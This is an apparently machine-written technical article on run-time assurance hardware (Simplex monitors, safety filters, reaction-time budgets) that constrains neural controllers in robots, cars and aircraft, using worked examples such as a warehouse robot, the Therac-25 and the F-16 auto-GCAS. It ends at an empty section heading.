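# Hardware architecture for controllers with a learned component: separating, monitoring and verifying the enforcement of safety constraints

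## What the controller consists of and what "verified enforcement" means

A controller is the part of a machine that reads its sensors and commands its motors, brakes or valves, usually many times a second. In some robots, vehicles and aircraft, part of the controller is now a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Engineers usually cannot prove that this learned component will never issue a dangerous command, because it is too large and nobody wrote down rules to check it against.

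One response is to leave the network unverified and place separate, simpler hardware between it and the actuators. That hardware checks every command and overrides any that would break a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this approach run-time assurance and note that it has many other names. It predates neural networks in control, and the unverified controller can be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An onboard collision-avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

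### One control cycle

The worked example is a warehouse robot that a neural planner steers at up to 2.0 m/s. Its brakes guarantee a deceleration of 2.0 m/s², so from full speed it needs 1.0 second and 1.0 metre to stop. A protective scanner, a laser rangefinder that sweeps the floor ahead, detects a person up to 4.0 m away. The safety constraint (a condition that must hold at all times) is that the robot must be at rest before it touches a person who walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The constraint allows a person to walk into a robot that has already stopped.

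When the robot runs on the planner alone, the network turns each camera image into a wheel-speed command. The motor drive turns the command into current, the robot moves, and the next image shows the result. Real-time systems commonly repeat this loop 10 to 100 times a second. If the network classifies a person crouching beside a pallet as part of the load and commands 2.0 m/s, the drive delivers 2.0 m/s, because no other component checks the command.

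With an enforcement channel added, the planner's output becomes a request. A monitor receives the requested command, the scanner's distance readings and the wheel speed, and calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after one more cycle of that command. If it could, an actuator gate passes the command to the motors. If not, the gate disconnects the planner and connects a backup controller, which in this robot only brakes. This switching rule is known as Simplex. Every command must pass through the gate, and the planner cannot operate it.

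The monitor has to look ahead because a state can satisfy the constraint even when a violation has become unavoidable. At 2.0 m/s and half a metre from a person, the robot has touched nobody, but it needs a full metre to stop. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the constraint satisfied, and the gate must switch before the robot leaves it. Hobbs and colleagues call it the safe set and give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

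### The claim

"Verified enforcement" means that someone has established a particular sentence about this arrangement. For every starting state in the recoverable set, every sequence of outputs from the learned component, every behaviour of the surroundings within stated assumptions, and every fault on a stated list, the constraint holds at all times. In symbols:

$$\forall x_0 \in R,\ \forall u,\ \forall w \in W,\ \forall f \in F,\ \forall t \ge 0:\quad \varphi(x(t)) \ge 0$$

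Here *R* is the recoverable set, *u* is the sequence of the planner's outputs, *W* is the assumed range of surroundings, *F* is the list of faults, and φ is a function of the physical state *x* that is non-negative exactly when the constraint holds.

The guarantee is useful mainly because it holds for every *u*, including a good plan, a random one, a value stuck at maximum and no output at all. The proof therefore needs no facts about the network, and retraining the planner does not invalidate it. Hobbs and colleagues say a main advantage of the approach is that verification becomes no harder as the primary controller grows more complex. They add that the mechanism does not remove the need for some confidence in that controller. If the planner constantly requested unsafe commands, the warehouse robot would be safe but would hardly move.

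The other quantifiers are restricted, and a reviewer should read the restrictions closely. *W* contains people who walk at up to 1.6 m/s and floors on which the brakes achieve 2.0 m/s². A running child or a patch of oil is outside *W*, so the guarantee does not cover either. *F* might contain any single broken wire, stuck memory bit or lost power supply. Two such faults at once may be outside *F*, in which case the designer has to show that the combination is rare enough.

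The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the sentence to be true. In the robot, these are the scanner, the monitor, the backup controller, the gate, the brakes and whatever powers them. Chow, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control*, a proposal for self-driving cars, that the designer must also show that nothing outside the trusted base can make it fail. Safety engineers call this property freedom from interference. A planner that could overwrite the braking distance in memory it shares with the monitor would violate this property.

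The evidence for the whole claim also varies in kind. Chow and colleagues describe a safety case as a chain in which some links can be proved mathematically, such as that the code meets its specification, while others, such as the properties of physical sensors, rest on expert inspection. "Verified" enforcement therefore always depends on some evidence other than mathematical proof.

### Random faults, design faults and the state after a fault

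The enforcement channel can have random hardware faults and systematic faults. A random hardware fault is a physical event, such as a part wearing out or breaking, or radiation flipping a bit. Nobody can predict when one will occur in a given unit, but engineers can measure the average rate over many units. A systematic fault is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the start. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this distinction in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They observed that software does not wear out, so a program either is or is not correct with respect to its specification. It fails at seemingly random moments only because the inputs that trigger the failure arrive from outside at random moments.

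Random faults and design faults need different remedies. Duplication protects against random faults if the copies fail independently, which Butler and Finelli consider a reasonable assumption where the units have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and adequate shielding. These precautions do not protect against a design fault. If an engineer has entered a braking deceleration of 3.0 m/s² where the brakes guarantee only 2.0, two perfectly isolated monitors will pass the same dangerous command in the same cycle. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event or shared error disables several channels together. A trained network's errors count as design faults, because a second copy with the same weights makes the same mistake about the same image.

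How a part behaves after a fault matters as much as how often it fails. A fail-silent part produces no output after a fault, while a fail-operational part continues to provide its essential function. The robot has a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without harm, which is standstill with the brakes on. Fail-silent enforcement is therefore enough, so long as the hardware stops the robot when the enforcement output ceases. Brakes that are applied by springs and held off by electric current do this by construction, because a monitor that has failed silent supplies no current. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, which requires more channels and a way to identify the faulty one.

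The third and most worrying possibility is that the robot's monitor keeps sending "acceptable" whatever the scanner reads. The robot behaves normally, perhaps for months, because the planner seldom errs. A defect that disables enforcement and that no test has revealed is called a dangerous undetected failure.

### Integrity levels

Standards express how reliable a safety function must be through integrity levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849, for the control systems of machinery, has performance levels PL a to PL e. Both tie each level to a band of dangerous failures per hour of operation:

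| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | PL a |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b and PL c (boundary at 3 × 10⁻⁶) |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none |

The SIL bands in the table apply to functions that run continuously or are needed often, as the robot's are. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions needed less than once a year. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, sets upper limits instead of bands. Random hardware failures must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C, and below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, the strictest level. Hobbs and colleagues cite a stricter threshold from commercial aviation, where an "extremely improbable" event has a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

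Even failure rates this low add up across a fleet. A thousand robots that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate five million hours annually. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the weak end of SIL 2, five robots a year would lose their enforcement; at 10⁻⁷, one would lose it every two years. For an accident to happen, the planner must also err before someone finds the fault.

The hourly figure covers random hardware faults, whose rate designers can calculate from the failure rates of the parts. They cannot calculate a rate for systematic faults, such as a mistake in a specification, so each level instead prescribes how rigorously developers must specify, review, test and document the design. A SIL 3 certificate therefore rests on both a calculated failure rate and a judgement about the development process.

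### Why test hours cannot establish the targets

It would be simpler to run the complete controller, network included, until the record speaks for itself. The statistics of failure-free operation show how long that takes. If a system has a probability *F* of failing in any one mile, it completes *n* miles without failure with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is no higher than *F*, the tester needs

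$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

failure-free miles. At 95% confidence this is very nearly 3/*F*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the formula to self-driving cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show a rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. (For a rate of exactly one per 100 million, the formula gives about 300 million.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To measure the rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it, the same cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

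Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now come close to the smaller number. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, which adds that this is still too little to isolate fatal crashes. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died when another vehicle hit them. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like count includes this one, and a single death raises the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles. The method works well for more common events. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the American insurers' research institute, using data from 50 million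 miles, found 81% fewer per mile.

At 25 miles per hour, the human fatality rate works out to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the SIL 2 band. Stricter levels are even harder to demonstrate. To support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a manufacturer needs 30 million failure-free hours, which would take a hundred robots running continuously 34 years. Any change to the software puts the earlier hours in doubt.

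Butler and Finelli had made the general argument more than two decades earlier. They took a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A single unit on test would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and with 10,000 units the first failure would still take 114 years. They then ruled out the obvious alternatives, including extrapolating from the improvement that testers see as they remove bugs. Using an earlier experiment, they calculated that one small program would need 23 bugs removed to meet the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

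The other approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. Suppose each of three versions errs once in a million executions and runs once a second. If they fail independently, the probability that two fail together in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they do not, it could be as high as 10⁻², and ruling that out takes as much testing as the original problem. Knight and Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Those programs were only modestly reliable, and Butler and Finelli conceded that no feasible experiment could settle the question for very reliable ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

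Harm requires that the planner issue a dangerous command and that enforcement fail to stop it. The probability of both is never greater than the probability that enforcement fails. The designer can therefore base the quantified safety claim on enforcement alone, assuming that the planner is always wrong. This means taking no credit for the planner's good behaviour, but the designer does not have to show that the two fail independently.

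Safety then depends entirely on the enforcement channel, and no practical amount of testing can show that its design faults cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The channel therefore has to be small enough to be verified by proof. Chow and colleagues cite the seL4 operating-system kernel, where a proof for about 10,000 lines of code ran to some 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. Such methods can verify a monitor that compares a distance with a threshold, but not a neural planner. Even then, a proof does not provide a measured failure rate, and relying on it for very high reliability means relying on reasoning, as Butler and Finelli also acknowledged.

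### The Therac-25

The best-documented case for independent hardware comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

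The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 were developed from machines that worked without a computer, and they kept those machines' hardware interlocks. In the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these mechanisms and relied more on software. Some interlocks remained, including one that cut the power after a hardware malfunction, but they did not cover software errors.

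In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. One software task positioned the turntable for the chosen mode while another set the beam parameters. If the operator made the correction after the second task had registered data entry as complete, the turntable moved to the position for the new mode but the beam parameters stayed set for the old one. Apparently no check compared the two. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads but by later estimates received 16,500 to 25,000 in under a second, and died after five months. Three weeks after the first accident, the same sequence fatally injured a second patient.

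The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using the machine. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing console entries. The protective circuits kept the beam off each time, so the fault that killed patients in Texas was, in Leveson and Turner's words, "just a nuisance" in Chicago. Engineers rarely get so close to a controlled comparison, but Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single cause. They also give much weight to AECL's poor software practice and its repeated assurances that an overdose was impossible.

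AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them, and it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without justification. The quality assurance manager later said the testing amounted to 2,700 hours of use. Even without a single failure, that much testing could only have shown, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about one in 900 hours.

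Leveson and Turner concluded that designers must assure safety at the level of the whole system, "despite software errors", and after the 1987 recall the Therac-25 received hardware safeguards against such errors. The Chicago fuses had also been blowing since the centre acquired its machine, but nobody found the bug responsible until people had died elsewhere. Someone therefore has to review each override as a report of a defect. A hardware backup is also not necessarily independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

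## Stating the constraint and budgeting the reaction time

### From a hazard to an inequality

A hazard analysis for the warehouse robot would include a hazard such as "robot strikes pedestrian". A circuit can't evaluate this because it contains nothing measurable, so the designer has to replace it with a condition on quantities that the enforcement channel can obtain in every cycle. For this robot, the distance *d* to the nearest object in the scanner's view and the robot's speed *v* are enough.

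The monitor can treat every object as a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. It then does not need to recognise people, and it does not matter that the planner mistook the person crouching beside the pallet for part of the load. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, simplified the data in a similar way for a small rover that drives itself along corridors. Their software discards every laser reading from above the rover's height of 0.5 m and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. Such code belongs to the trusted base because an error in it could remove a person from the data before the monitor runs.

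When the robot brakes from speed *v* at 2.0 m/s², it stops after *v*/2 seconds and travels *v*²/4 metres. In the same time the person walks 0.8*v* metres. The robot is therefore at rest before contact if it starts braking while

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{4} + 0.8v$$

At 2.0 m/s the right-hand side is 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6 metres, and the person's walking accounts for more than half. If a designer allowed only for the robot's braking distance of 1.0 metre, the robot would hit the person at 1.4 m/s.

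### The recoverable set

The pairs (*d*, *v*) that satisfy this inequality form the recoverable set of an ideal robot whose brakes act instantly. Let the margin *m* be the distance available minus the distance required:

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{4} - 0.8v$$

Under full braking, *d* shrinks by *v* + 1.6 metres per second. The required distance shrinks at the same rate, so *m* stays constant until the robot stops, or grows if the person stands still. If *m* is zero or more when braking starts, it therefore stays zero or more. Control engineers call the set of states where *m* is zero or more forward invariant, meaning that the state cannot leave the set while the backup controller is running.

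A recoverable set depends on the backup controller. A robot that could also steer away would recover from more states than one that only brakes, but its designer would have to prove more. For systems too complicated for a formula like the one above, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls whenever the backup controller acts. The states in which this quantity is below a fixed value then form a forward invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues warn that sets found by such methods can be much smaller than the largest one possible. An undersized set is safe, but the monitor will interrupt the planner more often than necessary.

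### The Simplex switching rule

Sha and colleagues proposed Simplex in 1994 to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison between Simplex and a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

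In each cycle the monitor uses a model *F* of the robot to calculate the state that the planner's command *u* would produce by the next cycle. The gate then applies

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } F(x,u) \in R \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *R* is the recoverable set and *u_b* is the backup controller's command. The proof is an induction over cycles. Suppose the state is in *R* now. If the gate passes the planner's command, the next state is in *R* because the monitor has just checked that it will be. If the gate passes the backup command instead, the next state is in *R* because *R* is forward invariant. A robot that starts in *R* therefore stays there, whatever the planner requests. If the model has a known error, the monitor has to check every next state that the error allows.

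The first half of this proof fails if the monitor tests only the present state. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2.0 m/s with a margin of 0.20 m, and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The present state is recoverable, so the monitor accepts the planner's command. By the next check, the gap has closed by 0.36 m and the margin is −0.16 m. The monitor then orders full braking, but the robot still touches the person at about 0.2 m/s. A monitor that tests the predicted state computes the −0.16 m margin one cycle earlier and brakes while the margin is still 0.20 m.

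The designer also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If the planner regains control as soon as its command passes the test, it may drive straight back to the boundary, and the gate then alternates between full drive and full braking. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup controller active until a separate release condition is met. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

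A variant called Neural Simplex returns control to the neural controller and retrains it during operation so that it later issues fewer unsafe commands. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combined this variant with switching conditions that take little computation, and tested it on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity grid. The constraints held even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs, and the monitor switched controllers only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

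Switching late matters to the people who use the machine. Musau and colleagues point out that a switching rule that always selects the backup controller is safe but useless. The F-16 developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers determined that an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

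### Filtering instead of switching

A switch has only two outputs, and a passenger or a stack of boxes will notice when it changes from one to the other. A safety filter instead changes the planner's command as little as possible. The usual version uses a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is non-negative inside the safe set. Among the commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

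the filter selects the one closest to the request. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. With α = 2 per second, a margin of 1 m may shrink at up to 2 m/s and a margin of 0.1 m at up to 0.2 m/s, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

For the warehouse robot, *m* can serve as *h*. If the planner requests an acceleration *a*, the margin changes at a rate of −(*v* + 1.6)(1 + *a*/2), and the condition becomes

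$$a \le \frac{2\alpha m}{v+1.6} - 2$$

At *m* = 0 this requires full braking. A filter generally has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle, but this robot has only one command to limit, so the filter takes the smaller of two numbers.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle approaching an obstacle while its primary controller commanded full acceleration. The two methods allowed the vehicle almost the same range of states, but the filter intervened more gradually and was slightly more conservative.

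Gradual intervention needs a large margin, and the warehouse robot has a small one. In an empty aisle, the monitor must calculate the margin as if a person were standing just beyond the scanner's 4.0 m range. At full speed the margin is then 1.4 m at most, with every part reacting instantly. The filter lets the robot hold 2.0 m/s only if α*m* is at least 3.6, so α must be at least 2.6 per second. Realistic delays reduce the margin to about 0.18 m (the calculation is at the end of this section), and α must then exceed 20 per second. With α that high, the filter acts almost as abruptly as a switch, so the simpler switch is the better choice for this robot.

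### Checking a stored plan at run time

The Simplex proof relies on a backup controller that keeps the state in *R*. It is easy to show that brakes can do this, but much harder to show it for an aircraft that must turn away from several others at once. A filter does not fully avoid the problem, because its optimisation may have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for that case.

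In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop the requirement to verify the backup controller. In each cycle, the learned component proposes a command, and the backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, extends it into a plan. The plan is a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and ends with one the machine can safely follow forever, such as standing still. The monitor simulates the plan. If the constraint holds at every step for every disturbance in the model, the monitor stores the plan in place of the previous one. Otherwise, it discards the new plan. The machine then executes the next command of the stored plan.

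The proof is again by induction, since the remainder of a safe plan is also safe. It requires a safe initial plan and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one, but places no condition on either controller. If a check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and the machine continues with the stored plan, so slow computation reduces performance but not safety.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in simulation on groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. Their backup controller consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the minimum separation was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

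A margin of half a foot is a good result if the goal is to avoid interfering. It also shows how much the method depends on the model, because the monitor predicted the flights with the same equations that the simulation then used. Real aircraft meet wind and have imperfect sensors, so the monitor would have to check a range of possible flights for each plan. Black-Box Simplex removes the backup controller from the trusted base but adds the simulator and the plan memory. It would change nothing for the warehouse robot, whose only plan is to brake to a standstill, because the check of that plan is the inequality above.

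### The pendulum experiment

Nesti and colleagues built a complete Simplex loop for a Furuta pendulum and timed it. In this pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging rod balanced upright at the arm's end. A neural network with 769 parameters normally drives the motor, and a simple linear controller is the backup. Both run on one chip, where a hypervisor separates the network from the monitor and the backup controller.

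The state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. The monitor calculates *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a 4 × 4 matrix. The researchers chose *P* beforehand so that the ellipsoid of states with *x*ᵀ*Px* below 1 is as large as possible while still fitting inside the linear backup controller's recoverable set. When the value reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup controller. The network regains control only when the value has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. In one test, a push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again.

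The ellipsoid test takes about 20 multiplications, and the slowest of 10,000 runs lasted 0.38 microseconds. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. The round trip from the control task to the network took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest one finished with 24 microseconds left, or 0.6% of the control task's period.

That margin is thin, and the sample behind it is small, since 10,000 cycles of 4 milliseconds last only 40 seconds. If overruns are independent, 10,000 cycles without one show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 will overrun, by the 3/*F* rule for failure-free tests. At 900,000 cycles an hour, the data are compatible with about 270 overruns an hour.

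An overrun need not be dangerous, because the monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived from the network, and the backup controller can take over if none has. Almost all of the 3,976 microseconds are spent on the network, its operating system and the communication with them. The slowest times for everything else (reading the sensors, the ellipsoid test, the switching logic and the handling of messages) add up to 13 microseconds. The thin margin therefore mostly affects how often the backup controller takes over from the network. To claim more than that, a designer still needs a calculated worst case for the 13 microseconds, because the true worst case could be longer than the measured maximum.

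The more serious gap is that Nesti and colleagues' monitor tests only the present state. They acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead, since a single bad command could carry the pendulum past the ellipsoid and out of the true recoverable set. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were tight and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the backup controller failed to recover, though they say this is not an absolute guarantee.

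Their timing figures suggest that the prediction would have fit in the task's 2 milliseconds. With a linear model, it takes about 20 more multiplications, roughly as many as the ellipsoid test. A designer could instead calculate how far *x*ᵀ*Px* can rise in one control period at maximum motor voltage and lower the switching threshold by that amount. Without one of these steps, the pendulum demonstrates Simplex successfully but does not meet the conditions of the Simplex proof.

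### How long a reachability check takes

The ellipsoid test is fast because the difficult calculation is done in advance. Calculating in advance is impossible when obstacles move or the monitor must check a new plan every cycle. The monitor can then use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the machine could reach within a short time, given the possible sensor errors and disturbances. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still presents real-time reachability as a basis for Simplex switching.

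Musau and colleagues applied it to a one-tenth-scale self-driving racing car. Their monitor calculates the area the car could reach under the requested command, and the backup controller takes over if that area overlaps an obstacle or the area an opposing car could reach. They assume the opponent keeps its speed and direction over this short period. A pedestrian can turn round in less than a second, so the warehouse robot needs the more cautious assumption that the person always walks towards it.

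Mehmood and colleagues timed such checks for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in total. A check took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensor readings and about 2 milliseconds with disturbances at every step. That would be negligible for the warehouse robot but would use up the pendulum monitor's entire period. Neither figure is a worst case, and both come from a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor, which is usually much faster than a safety processor.

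Their aircraft were harder to check. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor core simulating fifteen would run less than 4 times faster than real time. The controllers choose new commands every two seconds, and in that time one core could simulate about seven seconds of flight for all fifteen. Many checks might therefore finish too late, and the aircraft would have to fall back on their stored plans.

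Musau and colleagues also describe a faster method by Allen and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model to approximate the reachable set. The method cut computing time by four orders of magnitude, but its guarantees are only statistical. A monitor that relied on it would bring a learned component back into the trusted base.

### The robot's reaction budget

The stopping distance of 2.6 m assumed that the brakes act the moment a person comes into range. Let *T* be the time from that moment until the brakes reach their full 2.0 m/s². The robot and the person approach each other at 3.6 m/s during this time, so the distance needed is

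$$D = 3.6\,T + 2.6$$

With a scanner range of 4.0 m, *T* can be at most 1.4/3.6 = 0.389 seconds. Everything between the person's arrival and full braking has to fit into that time.

The rover that Nesti and colleagues built gives a realistic figure for the scan. Its laser scanner completes ten sweeps a second, and the rest of the software runs at the same rate. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period of detecting it. If the warehouse robot has a scanner of the same speed, a person may come into range just after the beam has passed and wait 100 milliseconds for the next measurement. If the scanner transmits only complete sweeps, up to another 100 milliseconds can pass before the monitor receives it. The other figures in this budget are assumptions, which a designer would replace with guaranteed values for the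 actual parts:

| Stage | Time allowed | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner: wait for the beam, then complete the sweep | 200 ms | 0.72 m |
| Monitor: receive the data and decide | 20 ms | 0.07 m |
| Gate: disconnect the planner | 20 ms | 0.07 m |
| Brakes: build up to full force | 100 ms | 0.36 m |
| Total | 340 ms | 1.22 m |

The robot needs 3.82 m in all, which leaves a margin of 0.18 m, or 49 milliseconds. The scanner takes up more than half of the total, and a faster processor for the monitor would gain almost nothing.

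The budget also sets the minimum distance that the monitor compares with each reading. At 2.0 m/s, the monitor accepts the planner's command only if the nearest object is at least 3.82 m away. At 1.0 m/s, the minimum is 1.93 m. For *v*, the monitor uses the current speed or the requested speed, whichever is higher. This comparison includes the one-step prediction because the 340 milliseconds include the wait for the next sweep. The hardware needs only a comparator and a short table of speeds and distances.

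If a shelf blocks the scanner's view beyond 2 m, a person can appear at that distance, so the robot has to slow to about 1.0 m/s before it reaches the corner. Under the constraint, the robot also may not move towards an object closer than 0.54 m, the distance a person walks in 340 milliseconds, so it could never dock with a pallet. The designer has to write a separate constraint for docking, perhaps with a much lower speed and a barrier that keeps people out.

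If one sweep fails to arrive and the monitor keeps using the previous one, *T* rises to 440 milliseconds and the distance needed rises to 4.18 m. That is 0.18 m more than the scanner's range, so a single lost message is enough to violate the constraint. In the worst case, the robot touches the person at about 0.2 m/s.

Lowering the top speed from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s would let the robot miss one sweep and still stop in time. A scanner that takes 40 milliseconds per sweep would reduce the total to 220 milliseconds and let the robot miss four in a row. The solution with the smallest drawback is a timer that makes the monitor brake whenever a sweep is overdue. The timer can wait at most the spare 49 milliseconds, and the brakes come on almost as early as if the missing sweep had detected a person. If the next sweep arrives and detects a clear floor, the robot has lost at most 0.2 m/s of speed.

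## Choosing the arrangement of channels

### Whether the machine can stop without its main computer

The number of computers the controller needs and how they are connected depend mainly on whether the machine can reach a safe state without its main computer. The warehouse robot can, because its safe state is standstill with the brakes on, so fail-silent enforcement is enough.

A car on a motorway cannot stop easily. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking at 6 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 75 metres. If the road curves with a radius of 1,000 metres and the car brakes in a straight line, it ends up 2.8 metres to one side of its path, which is most of a lane. Even an emergency stop therefore needs steering. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also point out, in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, that stopping in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel can itself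 be dangerous.

In an ordinary car, the driver takes over when the electronics fail. At Level 3 of SAE International's scale of driving automation, the driver may look away but must take over on request. From Level 4 the car has to reach a safe state by itself, and Stolte, Graubohm and colleagues (2021) note that developers can then no longer include the driver in the safety concept. Elektrobit's *The Safe State* (2015), a supplier's presentation, estimates that a car may have to drive on for 7 to 15 seconds at Level 3 and for several minutes at higher levels. At 30 m/s, a car travels 210 to 450 metres in 7 to 15 seconds. Engineers call the drive to a safe stopping place, such as the hard shoulder, a minimal risk manoeuvre.

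Speed and surroundings matter more than the type of vehicle. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for a slow parcel-delivery vehicle. It calculates a zone around the vehicle from the speed, steering angle and braking path, and triggers an emergency stop if a laser scanner detects an obstacle inside. Only a human safety driver, who may be at a remote control centre, can release the brake. Stopping and waiting for the driver is a reasonable safe state on a delivery round but not in fast traffic.

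Some smaller aircraft can deploy a parachute in an emergency, which gives them a crude safe state, but an airliner has no equivalent. An aircraft or car that must keep operating after a fault needs a second working channel, and Schorn (2021) describes the choice among such designs as a trade-off between redundancy and cost.

### A watchdog, or a planner and a monitor

The arrangements are easiest to compare by following one fault through each. Suppose a memory fault freezes the main computer's output. The computer keeps sending correctly formatted messages on time, but each contains the same command, which is to drive straight ahead at 2.0 m/s in the robot and to turn slightly left, towards the central barrier, in the car.

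The cheapest protection is a watchdog, a timer that the main computer must reset at regular intervals. If the computer crashes, the timer runs out and the gate disconnects it. The computer with the frozen command still resets the timer, however, so the robot drives into the person. PlusAI, a developer of self-driving trucks, says that a second computer monitors the health of its main one and stops the vehicle if it detects a fault. This could catch the frozen command only if the health check includes the commands themselves.

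A monitor that checks commands does catch it, and the robot brakes once the person comes within 3.82 metres. Engineers call a planner with such a monitor a doer/checker pair. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Carnegie Mellon University patent, explain that the monitor can be much simpler than the planner because the planner must search a huge space of possible paths, while the monitor only has to simulate a single path on a map of obstacles and reject it if it crosses an occupied square.

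In the car, the pair detects the fault equally well, but disconnecting the planner leaves nothing to steer it. A second pair, with its own power supply and data connections, can take over when the first stops sending output. But if both pairs run the same software, they share its design faults. Koopman and colleagues add that writing separate software for each pair at least doubles the cost, and they doubt that anyone knows how to write even one full driving program to the required standard. Most proposals therefore make the channels different or give the second one an easier task.

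### Three channels and a vote

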